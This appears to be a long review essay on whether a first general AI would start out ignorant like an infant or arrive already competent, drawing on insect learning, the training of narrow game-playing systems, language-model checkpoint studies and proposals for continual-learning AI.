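The belief that insects are little machines owes a lot to Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist who wrote of their "machine-like obstinacy". The standard example is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to look around. If someone moves the cricket a short way while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it may repeat this many times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used such behaviour as a model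 of mindlessness.

Antikythera's *Generality*, a book chapter on natural and artificial intelligence, however, quotes a 2013 reappraisal of the wasp test which reports that many wasps take the cricket straight into the burrow after a few trials. Fabre himself warned that an insect is not a machine and that anyone who expected every wasp to behave exactly as he described would be disappointed.

Honeybees fit the comparison even less well, because their range of behaviour is much wider than that of a program that only plays chess. They build elaborate nests, regulate the temperature inside, care for larvae, find their way over long distances and tell other bees where food is. Hardly any vertebrates except humans and perhaps beavers rival them at building homes. Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, note that many insects have highly varied movements and complex societies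 despite very small brains. They add that attention, a sense of number and something like sorting objects into categories may need very few neurons.

Bees also learn a lot, and quickly. A honeybee can learn to associate a scent with sugar water after one to three pairings, and a colour after a handful of visits. Before a young worker starts foraging, it makes several short flights near the hive and learns what the hive looks like and where it is. This quick learning is still training in the ordinary sense.

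An experiment with desert ants shows how an inborn skill can depend on a learned fact. In 2006 the biologists Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk about ten metres from their nest to some food. They then put some of the ants on stilts and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts walked too far and those with shortened legs stopped too soon. Apparently they were measuring distance by their steps. When the same ants later walked both out and back on their altered legs, they judged the distance about right. No ant had taught them to measure distance this way, but each had to learn on its own journey how far it was from home.

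Other experiments concern tasks that bees never meet in the wild. *Generality* lists several:

- Bees have learned to tell human faces apart.
- They can wait up to 36 seconds for a delayed reward.
- After a robotic spider has briefly trapped them on an artificial flower, they inspect similar flowers more carefully before landing.

Bumblebees have also learned to pull a string to reach sugar water. Experimenters trained the first bees in several steps, because only a few could work it out unaided. Many more succeeded after watching a trained bee from a distance.

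In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to move a small ball to a marked place for sugar water. Bees that had watched another bee do it learned more efficiently than bees that had seen a hidden magnet move the ball or had seen no demonstration. The demonstrators had moved a ball a long way, but the observers used whichever ball was closest to the target, even when it was a different colour.

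Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a harder problem in 2024. A bee had to open a puzzle box in two steps and received food only after the second. Bees left alone with the box never opened it. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. About a third of the untrained bees that watched these demonstrators then learned to open the box without ever receiving that reward.

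These experiments show what bees can learn with help, and a bee in a meadow may never learn anything as odd. But the experiments make it hard to attribute the bee's early competence to a few fixed routines, because trained bees could master tasks that no ancestor had faced. Deep Blue, by contrast, could not have learned draughts however many games it was shown.

*Generality* goes further and treats instinct as a greater burden than learning, because an instinct has to be in the genome, which every cell copies, and can change only over many generations. Learning lets an animal adapt to local and temporary conditions, and bees learn a lot in a life of a few weeks. This seems to conflict with Zador's view that short lives favour inborn skills, but the two are easier to reconcile if inborn wiring makes the learning fast. The desert ants, for example, learned the distance in a single walk because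 they already had a way to measure it.

### What narrow systems needed before they were ready

The comparison is also weak on the machine side, because most famous narrow systems needed a great deal of preparation that their users never saw.

*Raising AI*, by Bieger and colleagues, describes how developers typically built a learning system in 2014. They chose which features of the task the system should use, set the rewards, and let it practise, perhaps on examples that people had labelled. Someone who used only the finished system would not see this work.

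The table gives the preparation behind four well-known systems, according to their developers. Later systems have overtaken all four.

| System | Task | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | Years of engineering; about 8,000 features for judging a position; a hand-made book of about 4,000 opening positions; a database of 700,000 games |
| DQN (2015) | Atari video games, one network per game | 50 million screen frames for each game, or about 38 days of play |
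| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 4.9 million games against itself in about three days |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, a team video game | About 45,000 years of play against itself in ten months |

Deep Blue fits the comparison with insects best, because it needed hardly any training. Instead, IBM's engineers programmed much of the knowledge it used to judge chess positions, and grandmasters helped them choose its opening moves. If we treat the engineers' work as the equivalent of evolution, Deep Blue resembles an insect with inborn routines, though it lacks an insect's ability to learn.

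DQN, from the company DeepMind, is a better test of whether narrow systems are ready early *because* they are narrow. DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games, and trained a separate network for each. Each network was narrow, since it could play only its own game, yet it began by pressing buttons more or less at random. After 38 days of play on each game, the networks scored over 75% of a professional games tester's score on more than half of the games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours.

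So even a very narrow system can start out incompetent. The DQN networks were ready to play only after training. The tester's two hours, like the teenager's 20 hours of learning to drive, leave out a lifetime of earlier learning. Still, the 38 days show that a narrow system took a long time to learn even a simple video game from nothing.

AlphaGo Zero, also from DeepMind, began with the rules of Go and random moves, without records of human games. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as it did in three days. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days, over about 29 million games. Computers play so fast that this training looks brief when measured in days, which may be one reason people think narrow systems need little of it.

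OpenAI Five prepared for ten calendar months before it beat OG, the reigning world champions, at a restricted version of Dota 2 in April 2019. Spectators saw a team of computer players that was ready when the match began. None of the four systems was still learning during the matches and tests that made them famous.

Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, is a more recent case in which someone watching the system succeed could easily miss the preparation. Its developers gave it about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. It learned from these to predict what would happen next in the game, and then practised inside its own predictions. It never practised in the real game, so a test there was in one sense its first day. It sometimes obtained a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

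### An opposite prediction from the same systems

On the insect comparison, narrow systems need little training and are no guide to a general one. A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2012. The commenter pointed out that even narrow systems needed long training, and inferred from this that a general system, with far more to learn, would need an education much like a human child's.

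The commenter was right about the training. DQN, AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, which all appeared later, support the point. Only hand-built programs such as Deep Blue are real exceptions.

The prediction of a childlike education is weaker, because no teacher explained anything to DQN's networks and AlphaGo Zero trained without contact with human players.

Narrow systems also do not show how long a general system would take to train. At DQN's rate, learning 49 games separately took about five years of play in total, and thousands of tasks would take an absurdly long time. But learning one task can help with another, which researchers call transfer. *Raising AI* notes that varied training tasks encourage transfer, but it also warns of the opposite problem, catastrophic interference, in which a system forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. How much training a general system needed would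 depend on how much its design produced each effect, and game players trained separately provide no evidence about either.

### What a machine can start with

The claim that narrow systems need little training after switch-on is therefore true only if switch-on means the day they go into use. The claim is true of insects in a similar sense. By then, evolution has supplied most of a bee's abilities, engineers have written Deep Blue's, and an earlier training run has produced AlphaGo Zero's. If switch-on means the first run of an untrained network, the claim is false for every learning system in the table.

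A defender of the comparison might accept all this and still say that a general system has to start like an altricial animal. Animals do seem to follow this pattern, since those with the most flexible adult minds tend to have long childhoods. Sloman and Chappell suggest this could be because the abilities of some adult animals are too rich to fit in their genes. Zador's calculation makes this plausible for humans, because a one-gigabyte genome could not specify everything in a fully educated brain.

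Machines don't have this limit, because developers can copy a trained network's weights. The weights of Olmo 3 7B take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, 14 times the upper limit Zador gives for the human genome.

Zador suggests that animals may benefit from passing so little information from one generation to the next, because this limit may lead evolution to favour general rules over detailed solutions. For instance, the parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing have quite similar wiring. A machine that inherits everything might miss this benefit. That would give its makers a reason to pass on less, though they would still be free to pass on more.

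The other conditions that favour learning do apply to machines. A fully trained system would still have to learn local and recent facts, just as a young bee has to learn where its hive is.

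## The view that a general AI would arrive already competent

People who expect the first general AI to be competent on arrival think it will be a successor to today's large language models. They expect a company to train it once, at great expense, and then release copies. It would still have been ignorant at some point, but nobody outside the company would have used it then.

Developers have a financial reason to train a system before selling it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an undated review of arguments about sudden advances, suggests that training a system probably takes much more computation than running it. A company that can afford the training can therefore run a great many copies. It would have little reason to sell untrained networks and leave each customer to pay separately for the same training.

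### From random weights to a working assistant

A language model begins as a network with random weights. Its developers feed it text, and at each point it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. A training program then works out how each weight affected the probability of the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer.

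Developers follow progress with a number called the loss. For a single token it is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. It is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000, because it hasn't yet learned which tokens are more likely. Its loss is therefore about ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also assume equal token probabilities in a proof about the start of training.

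Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss turns the loss back into a number of choices. A loss of 2 gives e² ≈ 7.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On average, it now gives the right token nearly 6,800 times the probability it did before training.

That average combines easy and hard predictions. If a model gives the right token a probability of 90% half the time and 2% the other half, the two losses are about 0.1 and 3.9, and the average is again 2. The 90% cases would include the word after "once upon a", and the 2% cases would include the name a novelist gives the next character.

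After pretraining, a model can continue a text but may not do what a user asks. Given a question, it might write five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model then tries problems, and the training program changes its weights to make successful answers more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or computer code, no person has to grade each attempt.

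These later stages can reduce a model's breadth. Li and colleagues took copies of OLMo 2 1B from different points in pretraining and tuned each on the same collection of conversations. The longer the pretraining had lasted, the better the tuned copies predicted new conversations from that collection, but their predictions on a different collection stopped improving or got slightly worse. In another family of models, reinforcement learning increased reward but made answers less varied. A developer can therefore release a model that is highly competent at what it was last trained to do but less adaptable than it was before.

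All three stages normally happen before the public gets access to a language model. If the model has an equivalent of infancy, it must come near the start of the first stage.

### What models learn first

The loss falls smoothly for most of pretraining and doesn't show which skills a model has gained, so researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens and has 154 checkpoints. The first was saved before training, the next ten after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and the rest every thousand steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

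A model first learns which words are common. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 checkpoints with counts of words and phrases in the training text. The predictions came to resemble the frequencies of single words first, then those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest sequences tested. A model in the first of these phases would predict "the" almost anywhere, and a little later would predict it mainly after words such as "of" and "in".

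Models learn which form of a word fits a sentence before their representations of word meanings settle. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, gave models openings such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books" and "book" as the ending. Both the smallest and the largest Pythia model began to favour correct forms by about 100 million tokens. To track meanings, the researchers compared the numbers a network uses internally to represent a word with those at the end of training. In Pythia, these representations began to settle well after one billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion.

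In Olmo 3 7B they levelled off at about two trillion tokens, compared with 100 billion in Pythia. Each figure is about a third of the model's pretraining. A measure of closeness to the finished model depends on when the developers stopped training, so the 20-fold difference may not mean that the newer model took that much longer to learn what words mean. The order of events is therefore better evidence than the token counts.

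In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of skills. They gave 91 small tasks to models from four families, including Pythia, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They repeated the tests roughly every 20 billion training tokens, up to the first trillion. The models learned to copy a word first, then to capitalize letters and form plurals, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Arithmetic with several steps was among the last skills they learned.

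Different models learned the skills in a similar order. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, pairs of models averaged 0.81, and the lowest pair scored 0.64. Models usually learned tasks that combined two skills no earlier than the skills themselves, although 22 of the 76 cases were exceptions. The agreement between models was much weaker when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed level of accuracy. A weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task, so the fixed level is probably the better test, but the finding of a similar order depends on using it.

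Language models learn facts more slowly than phrases. Li and colleagues found that Pythia models' agreement with short phrases in their training text rose early and then levelled off or fell slightly, while their scores on a trivia quiz improved mostly after that early rise. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests one reason. On an artificial recall task, models stopped improving for a while before they learned precise facts, and during that pause they developed the internal connections needed for recall.

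The table gives the approximate timing for Pythia.

| Tokens | Share of training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | The model guesses almost evenly among all tokens |
| By 100 million | 0.03% | It begins to favour correct word forms |
| 1 to 10 billion | 0.3% to 3% | Its preference for correct forms levels off |
| After 100 billion | 33% | Its representations of word meanings level off |
| 136 billion | 45% | In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy begins to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text |

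Li and colleagues also printed samples of what OLMo 2 7B wrote during training. At step 1,000, it repeated itself without regard to the context, which they compared to echolalia, the repetition of other people's words. At step 920,000, it wrote coherently.

The naive state in the infant view does exist, and models mostly learn simple skills before the combinations built from them. But the state is very short. Pythia began to learn word forms within the first three-thousandth of its training. The largest model in these studies has 13 billion weights, and the companies with the most capable models don't usually publish checkpoints from training, so outsiders can't confirm that those models learn in the same order. Still, any model that starts from random weights starts out ignorant, and users will never see that stage if its makers release only the finished version.

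### Whether present models are still narrow

People who think a general AI would arrive already competent regard language models as early systems of a similar kind. If language models were narrow systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, their competence on release would be poor evidence of how competent a general AI would be when first switched on.

Even the small models that Liu and colleagues tested could each translate a word, pick a number out of a passage and draw a simple logical conclusion with a single set of weights, after seeing a few examples in the input. DeepMind's Atari system was narrower, because it needed a separate network for each of 49 games.

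The strongest models have succeeded in fields with little in common. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in cybersecurity, Claude played a part in the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, in Mollick's judgement, Claude Fable 5.2 did nearly expert work at a computer. These results make "narrow" a poor description, but they don't establish that any single model can do everything on the list, because they come from several systems and some are the developers' own claims.

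Some researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, call present models general. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, separates two meanings of the term. In the looser sense, a mind is general if it combines material from different subjects and responds flexibly to new situations, and Schneider thinks chatbots are moving towards this. In the strict sense, an AI is general only if its behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chatbots fall short of this standard in some ways and exceed it in others, so their makers would have to remove some of their abilities to meet it.

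The strict sense is a bad basis for a forecast because it counts superhuman skill as a failure. The looser sense makes the view that a general AI would arrive already competent almost true by definition, since general systems would already be in use and all of them were trained before they arrived. The view is more interesting if "general" keeps the meaning it has had so far. Present models come much closer to being general in that sense than a chess program does, and researchers still disagree about whether they are.

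### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it works like human intelligence, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange because its design, history and goals differ so much from those of any animal. It would be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and even within one field it might do brilliant work and also make mistakes that almost no person would.

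Their main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program names the wrong object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but humans have blind spots too, and nobody regards optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

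If Anyone Builds It's *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives further examples:

- In late 2022, researchers found a predictable series of moves that beat KataGo, one of the best Go players in the world, by making it blunder in a way that amateurs would not. Two years later, engineers still had not fully fixed the weakness.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck repeating itself in a simple Pokémon video game.
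- Models had trouble with clock faces and calendars that most ten-year-olds can read.
- When someone changed a well-known riddle so that it had a plain answer, models still gave the trick answer to the original.

The last three describe models of 2025, and newer ones may have overcome them. The page leaves open how long such weaknesses will last. But the checkpoint studies found similar gaps. Scores usually stayed at zero on tasks that included reversing the letters of a word, throughout the period that Liu and colleagues examined, even though the models learned to translate. A likely reason is that models receive text as tokens rather than separate letters. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues asked models for a word that goes with "rocking", "wheel" and "high". The answer was "chair", but the models gave "rock" a higher probability than any other option, apparently because it resembled a word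 in the question.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one absurd mistake nor one excellent score shows whether a system has general intelligence. This weakens the simplest version of the competent-arrival view, in which a general AI finishes training as competent as a well-educated adult. A system with strange intelligence could prove a theorem on its first day but fail to read a wall clock. The infant comparison fits it no better, because a baby is ignorant of nearly everything, while this system would have gaps scattered among great strengths. Its makers might not know where all the gaps were, since human weaknesses would be a poor guide to them.

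### Problems that people have already structured

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that the success of present models is largely due to people, a dependence he calls "anthropogenic debt". People choose the training text, the network design, the training method, the measure of success and the problem to solve. In his account, the machine only adjusts the weights. He compares the machine to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and walks across the line.

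Roitblat's main distinction is between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Chess is well structured, because the rules fix every position, every legal move and what counts as winning. Climate change is an ill-structured problem. Before a computer has a definite problem to work on, someone has to decide whether to remove carbon from the air or release less of it, and whether to protect Venice with barriers or raise the city. Roitblat thinks a general intelligence would have to make such decisions itself.

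Roitblat also doubts that present models can solve insight problems, which become easy only when someone sees them in a new way. In one such problem, a person cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. Trying one arrangement after another could take an enormous amount of time. The insight is that every domino covers one dark square and one light square, while opposite corners have the same colour. The board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat accepts that a model can repeat this solution, because people have published it, but he does not think a model could find such a solution to a problem nobody had solved.

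Part of this argument is less convincing than it used to be. If mathematicians confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a model will have helped to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years. It would be hard to explain that as repetition, because the model's training text can't have contained the answer. However, a mathematician was involved, and Riemann had stated the problem precisely in 1859, so the proof would be little evidence that a model can decide which problems are worth solving.

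Roitblat's list of human contributions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A student's brain is a product of evolution, and the student's language, textbooks and examination questions all came from other people, but nobody concludes that the student only adjusted some connections between neurons. The important question for both the student and the model is how much they can do with a new problem without further help.

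His more practical warning is about how people measure competence. In a 2024 study of medical diagnosis, Goh and colleagues compared a language model working alone with doctors who could use one. Roitblat points out that the researchers had spent a lot of time refining the model's instructions, while the doctors had little skill at writing instructions and only a few minutes to do it. Some of the model's apparent competence therefore came from the researchers. A general AI could look similarly capable in its maker's demonstrations and do much worse on its first day with customers who didn't know how to write good instructions.

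LeCun also rejects language models as a route to human-level AI, but his comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars concerns only how much experience a learner needs. A system that needs far more experience than a person can still be competent on release if its makers have enough recorded data and can afford the training. Its slower learning would matter much more for tasks that leave few records, such as following the habits of a particular office, because the system would have to learn them after release.

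### Continuity or a break

The competent-arrival view depends on the assumption that developers will train the first general AI with the same methods they use today. The checkpoint studies cover only systems trained with those methods, so they can't show whether the assumption is true.

A new kind of network would still get through its naive stage early in training if its makers trained it as developers train today's language models. Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of three different designs on the same text: a transformer, the usual design for language models, and two alternatives called Mamba and RWKV. All three went through the same phases, and after only 80 steps, or about 42 million tokens, they gave words very similar probabilities (a correlation of at least 0.93). Adding instruction tuning and reinforcement learning did not expose the public to the naive stage either,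 because developers do both before release. The assumption that a general AI would arrive already competent fails only if a new method moves much of the learning to after release.

AI Impacts' review gives some support for continuity. It measures a sudden advance by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the review had verified only about five such jumps. It found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it called the question open.

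This evidence is indirect. The review treats AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, as recent, so it does not cover what language models have done since. It also concerns jumps in performance, and a field's methods can change without a jump. For example, someone who studied Deep Blue in 1997 and assumed that engineers would always build the best game players by hand would have been wrong by the time of AlphaGo Zero, even if the programs' playing strength had risen smoothly in between.

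One argument in the review supposes that intelligence depends on a single, fairly simple method. If researchers haven't found the method, its discovery could bring a sudden advance and make present systems a poor guide to the first general AI. If they already have it in today's neural networks, they mostly need to add computing power and make adjustments, and the first general AI would be similar to present models but larger. AI Impacts thought the argument weak because people have invented many simple things without causing such jumps.

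Roitblat expects a break between today's systems and general AI, because he thinks general intelligence requires discoveries that nobody has made and that may never come. There might be no partly successful versions before then, he thinks, and progress could seem to stall until someone has the necessary insight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position suggests continuity instead. If generality is a matter of degree, with many kinds of task and no natural endpoint, the first general AI would be one more model in a series, and people might not agree afterwards which one it was. Every earlier model would have arrived trained, so there would be little reason to expect this one to be different.

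Uneven ability is another reason to expect the first general AI to be competent, even startlingly so. To replace a person in a job, a system has to be good enough at every part of it, including the part it does worst. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it was safe enough to drive in all conditions. Similarly, a model that had reached human level in its weakest skill would probably be far above it in many others. AI Impacts counters that a new technology seldom has to replace people all at once. Companies can use a system for the parts of a job it does well while people do the rest, so its best skills would already be familiar by the time it became general.

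AI systems could themselves make a break from the present method more likely. The review describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, so each advance makes the next one easier. AI Impacts doubted that the loop would be unusually fast. But even a moderate loop would add effort to the search for new methods, which makes it harder to assume that the present method will last until the first general AI.

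Even if the first general AI came from a new method, it wouldn't necessarily be ignorant when it reached the public. Its makers could still copy a trained system, and they would still have a commercial reason to finish the expensive learning before release. They would release an ignorant system only if it needed something they couldn't supply in advance, such as long experience of the place where it would work, or if it learned so quickly that its ignorance hardly mattered.

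## The view that a new kind of learner would start ignorant and catch up

Several researchers expect a general AI to do much of its learning after its makers switch it on. Some think it would learn so fast that its early ignorance would hardly matter. Others think it would need to learn things that it could learn only from the outside world. Like Bieger and colleagues in *Safe Baby AGI*, they expect experience to be very important, but they are less inclined to think a naive stage would keep people safe.

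### An undiscovered core of intelligence

The most alarming version is in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Byrnes believes human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. He expects AI that uses this method to be able to build a billion-dollar company from nothing without human help, as groups of people can, but he doesn't expect language models ever to do so.

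Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning system that starts out with random connections and has about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human line split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. About eight billion people have it now, and someone who wants to take up industrial design can learn it. He thinks copies of a single AI design could do the same.

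The cortex is good evidence that such a method exists, but weaker evidence that the method is simple, because the genome's rules for growing a brain could be very complicated. One commenter on the post thought the brain looked much more complex than a language model, and added that researchers had needed many years to develop modern language models even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

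Byrnes considers language models a poor guide to the new method because they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Imitation produces useful skills quickly, but he thinks it becomes much less helpful once a model has reached the limits of human knowledge. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on text without any grammar would not. Byrnes therefore compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate and had to learn from scratch.

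He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such an AI to human level, using a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training would be about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. He also guesses that, once the method had produced anything impressive, it would take 30 person-years of further work or less to reach superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at working things out in essentially every field. That might take two years, or it might happen within a single training run. He thinks the method itself is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

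These are guesses, and the one about computing rests on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs. He concedes that people rarely miss a very profitable invention for years, though they took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He compares the undiscovered method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. If mathematicians confirm the proof announced since then, it will show that a long-sought answer can arrive suddenly. But Claude's part in the proof would count against his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like programming software.

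The commenter's main objection was that weaker versions of the new method would appear first. Developers could combine them with language models and run them on very large computers long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They could also mix the new method with imitation, even if human brains rely on imitation less. This objection is convincing because developers already have an enormous amount of recorded knowledge and would have little reason to make a new system rediscover all of it, even if it could.

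### A student who learns on the job

Sutskever also expects a new way of learning, but he imagines a learner that starts out much more developed than a newborn. He told Patel that his company might produce a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who doesn't know very much. It would learn a profession on the job, partly by trial and error. He contrasted this with "dropping the finished thing" on the world.

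A 15-year-old can talk, read and use a computer, so the comparison suggests a system with a general education and no profession. On its first day in a hospital, it might be able to understand a medical textbook but not have read one yet. The gap between this system and a trained professional would be much smaller than the gap between a newborn and an adult.

Sutskever compares old skills with new ones to argue that such a learner is possible. People's ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given people a large head start in both. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people in the same way, yet he thinks people still learn them much better than models do. He infers that people have a better method of learning, as well as some useful inherited knowledge.

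He thinks part of the explanation may be a learner's sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices at once that she is driving badly, without an examiner marking each turn. AI researchers call a learned estimate of this kind a value function.

The inference is reasonable but not certain, because mathematics may draw on inherited abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as judging quantities and distances. Sutskever acknowledged that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge whether his method would work or how much the learner would know before its release.

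### Learning from experience

David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on the subject, also want AI to keep learning throughout its working life. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers are running out of useful human text, and that a machine can't learn from text what no person yet knows. They want AI systems to act over months or years and learn from the results.

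Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant. Today's developers often train a model on people's opinions of its answers, so an expert might reward advice that sounds sensible. Silver and Sutton would base the reward on what happened afterwards, such as changes in the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. If a user asked to get fitter, a separate neural network would decide how much each measurement should count, and it could adjust this if the user was unhappy with the results.

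AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, shows that a system can generate far more experience than it gets from people. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. A proof checker can give feedback immediately, but a health assistant may have to wait weeks to learn whether its advice worked.

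Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with suitable learning methods, is already a strong enough foundation to build on. They don't call for a system that starts with no knowledge. A system of the kind they describe could know a great deal on its first day and still have most of its learning ahead of it.

Silver's company has a more radical plan. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported that he was founding Ineffable Intelligence and had long argued that reinforcement learning was the only way to build AI that surpasses human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which invested in the company, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." It would discover everything for itself, from basic movements to the laws of physics, in a world built to teach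 it.

Investors have a reason to describe a company's aims boldly, and the company has not yet achieved these. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also backs the company, describes the goal more modestly as building systems that learn continuously and go beyond human knowledge. If Huang and Lin are right, the superlearner would be the closest of these proposals to a machine infant. But a world built for teaching sounds like a place where the system would learn before release, so customers might never see it in its early, ignorant state.

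### Evolution and childhood as a model

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a paper from Meta, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) base their design on animals. They complain that AI models learn essentially nothing after release, and that engineers make all the decisions about learning beforehand. Engineers choose the data, decide when the model should imitate and when it should practise, and rebuild it if conditions change. A toddler with a new toy decides for herself whether to try it at random, watch another child use it, or listen to an adult explain it.

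Their design would give a machine the same freedom. System A learns by observing and System B by acting. System M controls which of them learns at any moment, and from what. For example, it might start exploration when the machine's predictions keep failing and stop it once they improve.

Dupoux and colleagues don't want the machine to start empty, because no animal does. Human babies inherit a preference for looking at faces, which is little more than a liking for a dark T shape on a white background. It ensures that they see the right examples to learn from. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months experience has made them specialise in human faces.

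A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of the machine's genes. It determines what the machine is like at birth:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

The machine then learns from its environment one step at a time:

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

Each step changes A and B but leaves M unchanged. When a simulated life ends, the researchers score how well the machine did, and an outer process adjusts φ so that later machines start with better "genes". This process takes a lot of computation because a whole life provides only one score. Dupoux and colleagues think it would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of pieces of data to learn from. They call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous, broad learners are probably decades away.

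The table compares what each proposal would build in with what it would leave to learning.

| Proposal | Built in | Learned | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A method of learning like the brain's | Nearly all knowledge, starting from random connections | In a short training run, and later as new subjects come up |
| Sutskever, to Patel | An efficient method of learning and, by implication, a general education | A profession | After release |
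| Silver and Sutton | What today's models know, and a reward that users can adjust | Users' needs, the long-term results of actions, new discoveries | Throughout its working life |
| Ineffable Intelligence, according to Huang and Lin | A method of learning and a world to practise in | Everything, from movement to science | Continually, beginning in the practice world |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Starting states for A and B, and a fixed System M | Knowledge and skills suited to the environment | Over a lifetime, after simulated evolution |

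Byrnes and Ineffable Intelligence come closest to a learner that starts with no knowledge, but in both cases it could get past that stage in the laboratory, before release. Sutskever would release a learner before it had learned a profession, but it would already know far more than an infant.

### How long ignorance would last

Ben Goertzel of OpenCog proposed a practical version of the infant plan in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), which was to build an AGI "toddler" first and then teach and study it. The toddler would be a robot or an animated character that responds to requests such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks."

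In an online discussion of Goertzel's plan, one commenter asked why an AI should need more than five minutes of rich sensory data to reach an adult level. Another answered that recorded data alone might not be enough, and that the AI might have to try out behaviour on intelligent partners and learn from their reactions, as children do. At first its only partners would be humans, who are slow.

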